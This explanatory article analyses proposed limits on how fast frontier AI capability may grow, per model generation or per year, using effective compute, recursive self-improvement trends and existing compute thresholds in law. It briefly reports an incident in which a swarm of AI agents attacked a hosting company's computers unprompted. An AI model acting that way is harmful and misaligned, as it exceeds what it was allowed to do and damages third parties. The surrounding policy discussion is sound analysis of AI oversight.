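# Limits on AI capability growth per model generation and per unit of time

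## Effective compute, model generations and three kinds of cap

Limits on AI capability growth are rules that would slow AI development without stopping it. They concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, which a few companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind release in quick succession. Some proposed rules restrict how far a new model may exceed the one before it, while others restrict how much the best models may improve within a year. This difference is central to the subject because a company limited to small improvements per model could still make rapid progress by releasing many models.

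### Counting progress

The obvious quantity to limit is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). More compute lets a developer train a larger model on more data, which usually makes the model better. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

Raw compute leaves out a good deal, though, because researchers keep finding ways to get more from each operation: new model designs, better training recipes, better-chosen data. Algorithmic efficiency is the name for this part of progress. It states how much less compute a developer needs to reach a given performance than at some reference date, and Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, define algorithmic improvement in the same way. Write A for algorithmic efficiency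 and C for training compute. Effective compute, E, is their product:

E = A × C

Suppose a company trained a model last year with 10^26 FLOP, and set A = 1 at that date. This year the company uses four times the compute, 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Its researchers have also found methods that need only a third of the compute for the same result, so A = 3. Effective compute has grown by a factor of 4 × 3 = 12, which means last year's methods would have needed 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP to produce a model this good. A regulator who counted only operations would record a fourfold increase.

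A generation is a model that a given rule treats as a new step over a predecessor. The cycle time is the time from one generation to the next.

### How fast the two factors grow

Training compute is the better-known factor. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives growth of 5x a year for frontier language models since 2020, which means doubling every 5.2 months. Elsewhere, Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 4x to 6x. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the scientific evidence, also gives a central figure of 5x. If that trend held until 2030, developers could train the largest models with roughly 3,000 times today's compute.

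The growth of algorithmic efficiency is far less certain, with published estimates ranging from about 1.6x to about 60x a year. Several are near the low end. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, lists one estimate that the compute needed for a fixed performance halves every eight months (about 2.8x a year), another of about 3x a year, and a guess of about 4x by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a 2024 study for a range of 2x to 6x.

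Ho and colleagues estimate algorithmic gains of 6x a year, with a range from 1x to 50x. They first put 179 models on a single capability scale by combining results from 38 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. They then estimated the effect of compute from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because models within each family share a training recipe and differ only in the amount of compute. They attributed any improvement in frontier models that compute could not explain to better algorithms. The range is wide because the three families give different estimates of the effect of compute. Two of them imply algorithmic gains of 4x and 5x a year, while the third implies 20x, and Ho and colleagues say they do not know why the families differ.

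Estimates differ partly because researchers measure different things under the same name. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the figure of about 60x. It tracks the least compute anyone has yet used to match a capability level that other models had already reached. Developers who are catching up may well reduce the compute needed faster than leading developers advance. At the low end, Gundlach finds about 1.6x a year in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, but holds the amount of data and model size fixed, which excludes some of the ways methods improve.

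A deeper problem is that A may depend on C. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models of two designs, the LSTM, which was standard for language until about 2017, and the Transformer, which replaced it. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target for prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the compute levels of 2017 gives a gap of about 77 times. The benefit of switching to the Transformer therefore grew with compute. Gundlach and colleagues replace the single multiplier with a function f(C), defined so that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C.

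According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, part of what looked like a steady stream of new ideas may have been a few old ideas that gave larger gains as compute grew. If so, a rule limiting compute would also slow measured algorithmic progress. By contrast, Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms would still deliver about half of the usual yearly gain with compute frozen, though their model assumes that algorithmic gains are the same at every scale. The evidence from Gundlach and colleagues is also inconclusive, because they worked with models of at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far below the frontier, and had to extrapolate to larger ones.

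### Why logarithms

Growth of this sort multiplies, so two steps of 12x make 144x, and after a few years the raw numbers become hard to compare. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. The usual unit is the order of magnitude (OOM), a factor of ten. A 4x gain in compute is 0.60 OOM and a 3x gain in algorithms is 0.48 OOM. Together they make 1.08 OOM, or 12x. Compute that grows 5x a year gains 0.70 OOM a year, or 2.1 OOM (125x) over three years.

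| Factor | Estimate | Growth per year | OOM per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Epoch AI | 5x (4x to 6x) | 0.70 (0.60 to 0.78) |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Gundlach | 1.6x | 0.20 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2x to 6x | 0.30 to 0.78 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Ho and colleagues | 6x (1x to 50x) | 0.78 (0 to 1.70) |
| Algorithmic efficiency, catch-up only | MIRI | about 60x | 1.76 |

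Capability also seems to rise with the logarithm of compute. Ho and colleagues found that within a model family, the capability score rises by about the same amount each time compute grows by the same factor, so going from 10 units of compute to 20 matters about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. On average, a tenfold increase in effective compute adds roughly 0.39 points to the score. For comparison, the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, both released by OpenAI in 2025, is 0.56 points. This regular relationship is the main reason to use effective compute as a proxy for capability, although a rule could also use benchmark scores directly, or the length of the tasks that a model can finish.

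With compute growing 5x a year and algorithmic efficiency growing 3x, effective compute grows 15x a year. Using the low estimate of 1.6x for algorithms gives 8x a year instead, and using the estimate of 6x gives 30x.

Most of these figures describe the years up to 2025, and progress may have quickened since. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent about 11 weeks in 2026 working with Anthropic's internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI systems that help with the research. As a rough illustration, if the earlier rate was 15x a year (1.18 OOM),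 scores track the logarithm of effective compute, and compute still grows 5x a year, then effective compute now grows 2.23 OOM a year. Algorithms must supply 1.53 OOM of that, or about 34x a year, up from 3x. Each of these assumptions is open to challenge, and Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing more detailed estimates. Still, a rule that assumed A grows at a constant rate would be poorly supported.

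### Three ways to cap growth

Rent control offers a familiar parallel for each kind of cap.

A **ratio cap** limits a new model's effective compute to a multiple of its predecessor's, for example 4x, but sets no minimum time between models. It is like a rent rule that lets landlords charge at most 10 per cent more in a new lease than in the last one but sets no minimum lease length.

A **rate cap** limits growth per unit of calendar time, for example to 3x a year, however many models a company makes. Similarly, a city could forbid landlords to raise any rent by more than 5 per cent within twelve months, whether the tenant signs one lease or six.

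A **cumulative budget** caps total growth over a period, say 100x over five years, and leaves the timing to the developer. Similarly, if a city let rent rise by 30 per cent over ten years, a landlord could take the entire increase in the first month.

### Why the question became practical in 2026

For years, mostly theorists discussed such rules. In the summer of 2026, people inside the leading companies began to ask for them, or at least for the means to adopt them. On July 28, employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and other firms published a short letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives were among those who signed. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, counts 1,224 signatures and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic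 endorsed the text.

The letter starts from the companies' belief that they may be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress by an amount nobody can predict. Each company and each country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players who each protect themselves both end up worse off. The signatories asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the ability to set a limit, but they did not name one or, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, ask for a pause.

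Amodei went further on September 12 in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gave two reasons for his change of mind. One was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. He wrote that it had begun across the industry and that progress had become drastically faster since roughly that summer. The other was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company, that companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", and that governments then seek a global arrangement. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, includes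 speed limits on self-improvement among its principles for legislation. Amodei does not use "pacing" to mean a halt to training, but "limits on the rate" could describe a ratio cap, a rate cap or a cumulative budget.

People disagree over whether to slow down at all. Supporters argue that the present pace leaves too little time for safety research and public debate, and Amodei believes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. Opponents fear losing a race with China and delaying the technology's benefits. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes President Trump, who refused to slow down, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Some other critics want stronger measures than pacing. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, Representative Greg Casar demands a ban on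 uncontrollable AI. Others, such as Karpf (2026) in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, object to letting the industry police itself.

People who argue for slowing AI development have two separate worries, which call for different rules. One is that the jump in capability from one model to the next may be too large. Developers test each model to learn how it behaves and which safeguards hold, and they apply those lessons to the next. The lessons lose their value if the next model differs too much. Amodei had this worry after the Hugging Face attack, when he feared a swarm that behaved no better than the one in the attack but had much greater abilities.

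The other worry is that change comes too fast for legislators, security teams and safety researchers to respond, whatever the size of each step. Amodei's earlier essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. A hundredfold jump followed by five years without further gains would give institutions time to respond, but developers could learn little about the new model from tests of the old one. With small steps every few weeks, each model would closely resemble the last, but lawmakers would still be debating the first when the tenth came out.

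## Capping each model's step over its predecessor

A ratio cap answers the worry that a new model may leap too far past the last one. Number a developer's generations 0, 1, 2 and so on, and write E(n) for the effective compute of generation n. If r is the permitted ratio, the rule is:

E(n+1) ≤ r × E(n)

If r = 4 and the current model has 10^27 FLOP of effective compute, the next model may have at most 4 × 10^27 FLOP. The developer can reach that limit with more hardware, better methods or both.

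If developers also test each model before building its successor, the newest model never has more than r times the effective compute of one that people have already examined. This matters most near the point where models become dangerous. Suppose a harmful ability, such as carrying out a cyberattack without human help, appears once effective compute passes some level T that nobody knows in advance. The last model without the ability has E(n) < T, so the first model with it has less than r × T, or less than 4T if r = 4. A developer free to jump 100x could reach almost 100T, and would then encounter the ability in a strong form without having seen a weak one.

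Ho and colleagues found a relationship between effective compute and benchmark scores. It suggests that quadrupling effective compute adds, very roughly, 0.23 points to a model's score on average, or two-fifths of the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Covering the whole gap takes about 27x as much effective compute, so under a 4x cap OpenAI would have needed two intermediate models.

Intermediate models let a safety team carry over more of what it has learned, such as which prompts defeat the safeguards and which tests understate a model's abilities. The team can also predict the successor's test scores before training starts and compare the predictions with the results. If the predictions are badly wrong, the developer learns this after a step of only 4x.

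### Small steps and new abilities

The cap limits effective compute, but an ability can appear abruptly even when effective compute rises smoothly. For example, suppose a computer intrusion requires 100 consecutive correct steps, and a model gets each one right 97 per cent of the time. It completes the intrusion in 0.97^100, or 4.8 per cent, of attempts. If the next model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, it succeeds in 37 per cent of attempts. A benchmark of single steps would show an improvement of only two percentage points.

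Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that alarmed many people with its cybersecurity abilities, may be a real example of a roughly fourfold step. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* argues from benchmark scores that Anthropic made about half a year's normal progress in two months. If normal progress means the earlier trend of 15x a year, half a year is worth 3.9x, and the model would just fit under a 4x cap. The eight months in the essay's title would be worth 6.1x, which exceeds the cap. The conversion is crude, but it suggests that a fourfold step can be enough to change what people fear from a model.

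A smaller r would reduce this risk but not remove it, because no ratio guarantees that the next ability is harmless. A ratio cap makes developers more likely to see warning signs first, but they still have to look for those signs and stop when they find them.

### Ratio thresholds in company policies

AI companies have used ratios of this kind to decide when to test their models. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed it to evaluating a model for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of training, and every three months. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled or researchers made a major algorithmic breakthrough. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for an evaluation after every sixfold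 increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning (further training of a finished model).

These thresholds triggered evaluations but did not cap growth. A developer following Anthropic's rule could increase effective compute a hundredfold in a single training run if it paused to test at 4x, 16x and 64x, and it would have a reason to halt the run only if a result was bad. The same run would trigger six evaluations under a 2x threshold and two under a 6x threshold.

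Anthropic and Google DeepMind added a time trigger because a model can improve after its main training run. In a talk at Anthropic in September 2023, Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described the gains from better prompting, fine-tuning and scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks). Such methods can improve performance in one area more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and sometimes more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning often takes less than 1 per cent of the original training compute. A developer who counted only training compute could therefore miss a gain larger than the one expected from the compute increase that triggers a test.

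The version of Anthropic's policy in force since July 2026 includes a threshold for the speed of progress, which Cotra (2026) summarises in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic crosses the threshold when it observes or expects overall capability progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the acceleration plausibly comes from AI automating the research rather than from extra compute or other inputs. Capability scores follow the logarithm of effective compute, so doubling the rate of progress squares the yearly growth factor in effective compute, for example from 15x to 225x.

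Crossing this threshold does not oblige Anthropic to slow down either. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company plans by that point to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had published test results for its newest release, Claude Mythos 5.2, and tentatively judged that this model had not met the threshold.

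### How permitted growth compounds

A ratio cap compounds. After one generation effective compute may be r times its starting value, after two r × r, and after N generations:

E(N) ≤ r^N × E(0)

This formula does not include calendar time. If the cycle time is τ years, a developer completes 1/τ generations a year, and the cap permits yearly growth by a factor of r^(1/τ). The table gives this factor for r = 4.

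| Cycle time | Generations per year | Permitted yearly growth | OOM per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1 | 4x | 0.60 |
| 6 months | 2 | 16x | 1.20 |
| 3 months | 4 | 256x | 2.41 |
| 2 months | 6 | 4,096x | 3.61 |
| 1 month | 12 | about 17 million x | 7.22 |

The same ratio cap can permit anything from 4x to 17 million x growth a year, depending on the cycle time. The permitted annual growth is the ratio raised to the number of cycles in a year, so a developer who halves the cycle time squares it.

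These figures show the growth the cap would allow, and nobody expects a company to grow 17-million-fold in a year. A cap this high no longer restrains anyone, because a developer would run out of chips or ideas long before reaching the limit.

A cap slows a developer only if its models would otherwise have grown by more than a factor of r from one generation to the next. For a company growing by a factor of g each year, this happens when the time between generations is longer than log r / log g years. With g = 15 and r = 4, that threshold is 6.1 months, so the cap would slow a company that releases a new generation every eight months but not one that releases every four.

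The faster progress is, the shorter the release cycle at which a cap takes effect. If Anthropic's benchmark gains reflect effective compute, a rough estimate of its recent pace is about 170x a year. At that pace, a 4x cap takes effect on cycles longer than 3.2 months. The company could still avoid the cap's effect by making smaller steps more often, without cheating or artificially dividing one model into several.

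### When the cycles themselves shrink

The table assumes a constant cycle time, but recursive self-improvement is a reason to expect it to fall, because each model does more of the research than the last and so helps finish its successor sooner. Rodriguez points out that this would leave less and less time to verify a model before it helps build the next.

Suppose the first cycle takes six months and every later one is a third shorter. The cycles last 6 months, 4 months, 2.7 months, 1.8 months and so on. Although the list never ends, its sum does:

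6 + 4 + 2.67 + 1.78 + … = 6 / (1 − 2/3) = 18 months

On paper, endlessly many generations fit into a year and a half. Every one of them obeys the 4x cap.

| Generation | Length of its cycle | Time since the start | Permitted growth since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 4x |
| 2 | 4 months | 10 months | 16x |
| 3 | 2.7 months | 12.7 months | 64x |
| 5 | 1.2 months | 15.6 months | 1,024x |
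| 10 | about 5 days | 17.7 months | about 1 million x |
| 20 | about 2 hours | just under 18 months | about 1 trillion x |

The total time is finite if cycles shrink by any constant fraction, not just a third. If each cycle is q times as long as the one before, with q below 1, the total time is the length of the first cycle divided by (1 − q). For example, if the first cycle takes 6 months and each later cycle is a tenth shorter than the one before, the total approaches 60 months.

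Davidson used a toy example to explain what could cause such shrinking. One AI researcher needs three months to write three research papers, which double the efficiency of its own software, so the same chips can then run two copies. The next doubling is harder and takes four papers, but two copies finish them in two months. Had it taken eight papers, they would have needed four months, and progress would have slowed. Progress speeds up only if the effort per doubling grows by less than a factor of two. In the example it grows by a third, so the time falls by a third, as in the table. If that continued from a first doubling of three months, infinitely many doublings would fit into nine months.

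There is little empirical evidence on that factor. Davidson cited an Epoch AI analysis of programs that recognise images in ImageNet, a standard dataset, which found that each doubling of efficiency had taken slightly less than twice the effort of the one before. That ratio is just low enough for progress to accelerate, but Davidson called the data very noisy and doubted that they carry over to general AI. The acceleration would also be gradual. If effort grew 1.9x per doubling, each cycle would be only 5 per cent shorter than the last.

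No real developer could follow the table to its end, because the twentieth generation would leave two hours to train, test and deploy a model. The cycle time reaches a minimum before then, and how far the argument applies in practice depends on how long that minimum is.

### Are cycles getting shorter?

The best recent evidence on the speed of AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and what might stop it. Its researchers worked with the company from August 12 to October 29, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). According to thezvi, they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of past algorithmic gains, training compute, staff surveys and spending on AI agents,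 and held about 15 interviews. Anthropic declined a few of their data requests.

Overall, METR judges that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x. This range is wider than the interval around METR's benchmark estimate of 1.9x because it also allows for doubt about whether the benchmarks measure the right thing. METR guesses, with great uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of this acceleration.

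METR's figure is higher than Anthropic's earlier published estimate of 1.7x because it includes newer internal models. Those models make it hard to argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress otherwise kept its old pace, though thezvi notes that one could still argue this from public models alone.

The benchmarks cover well-specified tasks that a program or another model can grade, and progress on messier work may be slower. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low, which would make later growth look steep. Anthropic's employees reported being about 12 times as productive with the best internal model, but METR treated this as very weak evidence because they answered informal polls with little thought and one person's speed is not the same as the company's.

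Outsiders cannot check the most important steps. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though it accepts access to their models. It also published a conclusion that was probably unwelcome to Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning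 threshold.

The larger difficulty for the argument about ratio caps is that METR measured the rate of progress and not the time between models, so its headline figure fits two kinds of speedup. A company can double its rate by making each step twice as large on a logarithmic scale, without changing the time between models. A 4x cap would block that if the new steps exceeded 4x. The company can also double its rate by making steps of the same size twice as often, which no ratio cap would block.

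The three unreleased models METR examined give more direct evidence of the cycle time. The Indian Express reports that their training ended in July, August to September, and September to October, which puts them one to two months apart. If each model counted as a generation and the average gap were a month and a half, a developer would complete eight generations a year, and a 4x cap would permit annual growth of about 65,000x. Even at the faster pace of roughly 170x a year, each model would have exceeded the last by only about 1.9x, well below the cap.

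These three dates suggest that a leading company can finish new models every month or two with its current staff and equipment. They do not show that the gaps between models have shortened, and the models may have come from separate lines of work. A smaller model for cheap everyday use, for example, would not be a successor to a large one.

Longer records also show acceleration, though not the curve of the toy example. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capability index began to grow about 90 per cent faster in April 2024. Progress on METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete sped up by 40 per cent in October 2024. Both changes roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

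If cycles kept shrinking, the capability index would rise ever more steeply. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted several curves to data since 2023 and tested how well each predicted data points left out of the fit. Three of four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and two separate straight lines predicted them best. This looks like a change from one steady pace to a faster steady pace.

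The evidence therefore supports a modest version of the premise. Progress has sped up, AI probably causes much of the recent speed-up at one leading company, and new models already follow each other quickly enough to make a 4x cap very loose. Nobody has shown that each cycle is shorter than the last by a regular fraction, but the case against a ratio cap holds even if cycles stay constant at one or two months.

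### What holds the cycle time up

Training time is the most obvious lower limit on the time between model generations. A developer who discovers a better method usually has to train a new model from scratch to get the full benefit, which takes three months in Davidson's example. He expects retraining to slow progress considerably but sees ways around it. For example, if researchers have found improvements worth 10,000x, they could train for three months to get the full gain, or train for one month to get about 3,300x and start the next round two months earlier.

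A ratio cap would make short runs even more attractive. If a developer's methods have improved 12x since its last model, which trained for three months, a 4x cap lets it use only a third of that gain. The same chips could then train the permitted model in one month, and training for longer would exceed the cap. With Davidson's 10,000x improvement, the same calculation gives a run of less than an hour. Overheads would keep real runs from getting that short, but each permitted step would still take less time as the cap tightens or methods improve.

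Developers can also overlap their runs. A company could start a three-month run every month and finish a new model every month, so its cycle time would be one month even though each run takes three. This requires more chips, and it weakens the case for small steps, because the company designs the next model before it has learned much from the last.

Experiments may set a firmer limit. Davidson considers them the strongest objection to very fast progress, because researchers learn which methods work by running large trials that can take weeks or months, and extra AI researchers would also have to wait for the results. But AI researchers could use the available computers better by catching bugs before a trial starts, stopping it once the answer is clear, and learning more from each result. METR found no sign that experiments, data, compute or a shortage of new methods would hold Anthropic back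 in the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this finding because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

Companies need months or years to build data centres and order chips, so they cannot quickly multiply their compute. This limits how much a developer can grow, but it does not fix the time between models. A company with the same chips all year can train twelve small models as easily as two large ones, and it can achieve the capability gain the cap allows for each model through better methods alone. Whether methods can keep improving without more compute is an open question.

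Careful evaluation also takes time. METR's study lasted 11 weeks, during which at least one of the Anthropic models it examined finished training. The study looked at a company's research rather than testing one model's safety, but it gives a sense of how long a thorough outside review can take. If every generation had to wait for a review of that length, a developer could complete 4.7 generations a year. A 4x cap on each generation would then allow growth of about 700x a year, far above the earlier trend of 15x. Evaluation is also the easiest part of the minimum time between generations to shorten, because a company in a hurry can test for less time or let AI do the testing.

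If AI speeds up research, a ratio cap can permit much more growth per year, even if the speed-up stays within the limits that sceptics accept. Davidson describes a sceptical position, similar in spirit to views common among economists, that no amount of AI labour could make progress more than two or three times as fast, because something else always becomes scarce. For a company on a six-month cycle, a 4x cap permits 16x growth a year. If the cycle becomes twice as fast, the cap permits 256x a year, and if it becomes three times as fast, 4,096x.

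Davidson's own scenario is more extreme. He thinks AI that can do all of a research company's intellectual work might make software progress ten times as fast, enough to improve training methods 10,000x in a year. A cap of 4x per generation would allow that improvement over seven generations, or one about every seven weeks, which is roughly how often Anthropic's internal models already finish training.

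### Fitting the ratio to the floor

Defenders of ratio caps can reasonably reply that the endless series requires cycles that shrink towards zero, and real cycles do not. If cycles in the earlier example can't be shorter than three months, they last 6, 4, 3 and 3 months, so only four generations fit into 18 months and growth cannot exceed 256x. A one-month minimum allows seven generations and about 16,000x. In general, if every cycle takes at least f years, a ratio cap of r limits yearly growth to r^(1/f).

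To limit growth to a factor of G a year, the regulator can set the maximum ratio between successive models at r = G^f, where f is the minimum cycle length in years. For a limit of 3x a year, r is 1.73 if the minimum cycle is six months, 1.32 if it is three months, and 1.10 if it is one month.

The reply is mathematically correct, but it requires the regulator to guess how quickly companies will be able to work, while AI is changing how they work. Suppose the regulator believes that the floor is six months and sets the ratio at 1.73. If companies then learn to work on a two-month cycle, they can take six steps a year instead of two, and the cap permits 27x growth instead of 3x. In general, the permitted growth is G raised to the power of the ratio of the assumed floor to the true floor, so overestimating the floor by a factor of three cubes the limit.

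A law could guarantee the floor by requiring a waiting time between models. The ratio cap would then provide the bound only in combination with that waiting time.

Very small ratios are also hard to measure. If cycles can be as short as a month, a limit of 3x a year allows steps of only 1.10x. Ho and colleagues' range for algorithmic progress, 1x to 50x a year, is equivalent to 1x to 1.39x a month. With that much uncertainty, a regulator could not tell whether a new model had used a small part of its allowance or several times its allowance.

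## What counts as a step, and measured from which model

A ratio cap needs a definition of a step. Suppose a company wants to raise effective compute 16x. It can do so with one model, with four models that each double the last (2^4 = 16), or with sixteen models that each have 1.19 times the effective compute of the last (1.19^16 ≈ 16). A 2x cap per model forbids only the single-model route.

Reaching a larger model in small steps can take more total compute than training it directly. If the starting model took one unit of training compute, and the company trains every model from scratch with unchanged methods, a single 16x model takes 16 units, four doublings take 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 units, and sixteen steps of 1.19x take about 94. For a company short of chips, a very tight cap on step size would slow progress for that reason alone.

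The company needs no extra compute if it may count unfinished models. It can start one run planned for 16 units, save a copy of the model after 2, 4 and 8 units, and call each copy a generation. The whole series uses no more compute than the single jump, and every step after the first copy is a doubling.

### Where one model ends and the next begins

Developers routinely save these copies, called checkpoints, during a large training run, partly in case a machine fails. A regulator could refuse to count checkpoints as generations, but other cases are harder.

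A developer can keep training a model after release, for example with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. As Davidson noted, such work can improve a model as much as a large increase in training compute. It usually takes little compute itself. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) put the compute for fine-tuning at about 1 per cent of the main run's, and at 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of. The predecessor went through similar work, so part of the gain is not an improvement over it. Even so, a 4x cap that ignored later training could miss an improvement larger than the step it permits.

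A different problem is whether to count unreleased models. If only released models count, a company can build a model 16x beyond its last release and use it for research without breaking a 2x cap. If unreleased models count as predecessors, the company can build four models in private, each double the last, and release only the fourth. The public would see a 16x jump, and outside evaluators might have seen none of the models in between.

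In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, called the parent. The small model may be far better than the previous small model and still weaker than its parent. It is then a step down if the parent counts as its predecessor, but it might break the cap if the previous small model does, even though the company already has a stronger model.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret the EU's AI Act. They define a model broadly, because techniques such as distillation make it hard to say where one model ends. Under the guidelines, a model begins with the large training run that builds its general abilities, and anything its provider does to it afterwards counts as part of the same model.

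This definition would stop a company from evading a 2x cap by splitting a 16x run into checkpoints, because the whole run would produce one model. But the company could then keep improving that model indefinitely without taking a new step. If every version counted as a new model, the cap would cover those later improvements, but the company could split its progress into as many steps as it liked.

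A regulator can avoid this choice by deciding separately which versions must obey the limit and which may serve as the next baseline. For instance, a rule might require every version, released or not, to stay within 2x of the baseline, and move the baseline to a new model only after outside evaluators have finished testing it. A developer that made four private doublings would then break the limit at the second, unless evaluators had already tested the model from the first.

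### What existing laws add up

No current law caps growth in this way, but European and Californian lawmakers have had to decide how to count the compute used to train a model in several stages.

Under the AI Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. The total includes compute used for the main training run, fine-tuning and generating private synthetic data (training material written by a model). If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps 10, the compute for all 100 counts. A developer who builds on an existing model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) must also include the compute that produced them. Sixteen short rounds of training on one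 model therefore count the same as one long round that uses the same total compute.

The EU rule's count leaves out both the compute that trained a distillation parent and the research that leads to more efficient training. A company could train a parent with 10^26 FLOP and distil it into a small model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, including the compute for the parent's answers. The small model would stay below the threshold even if it performed almost as well as its parent on many tasks. Similarly, if a company learns to reach the same performance with a third of the compute, its count falls by two-thirds. The rule therefore measures training compute, C, but misses most of algorithmic efficiency, A.

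Under a second rule in the guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of a new model if its changes use more than one third of the original's training compute. For an original that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 10^25 FLOP. The law firm Orrick's summary, *EU Commission* (2025), also interprets the rule as applying only to outside modifiers, which means that the original provider's further training never makes a new model.

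The one-third rule covers a large retraining by another company. It would miss most fine-tuning if the shares that Heim and Koessler give are still typical, but those figures date from before reasoning models made long reinforcement-learning runs common. The guidelines' passage on modifiers also gives no method for adding up several changes. Three companies could each add 30 per cent of the original model's compute, one after another, and each could argue that it had stayed below the threshold. The European Commission expects few modifications to reach the threshold at present and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

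California's Senate Bill 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. If a company trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and then adds two rounds of fine-tuning of 2 × 10^25 operations each, the model passes the threshold during the second round.

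An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, handled fine-tuning differently. It had a separate category for models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues. Neither of the two rounds in the example would have reached that level alone, but the running total in SB 53 counts both.

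SB 53 also applies to some models before release. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months by default. By contrast, the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. That exclusion matters if developers use unreleased models for much of the research on their successors.

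Like the EU rule, SB 53 counts operations and gives no extra weight to better methods. A developer must publish a report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, but each large developer decides what counts as substantial and explains how in its own safety framework.

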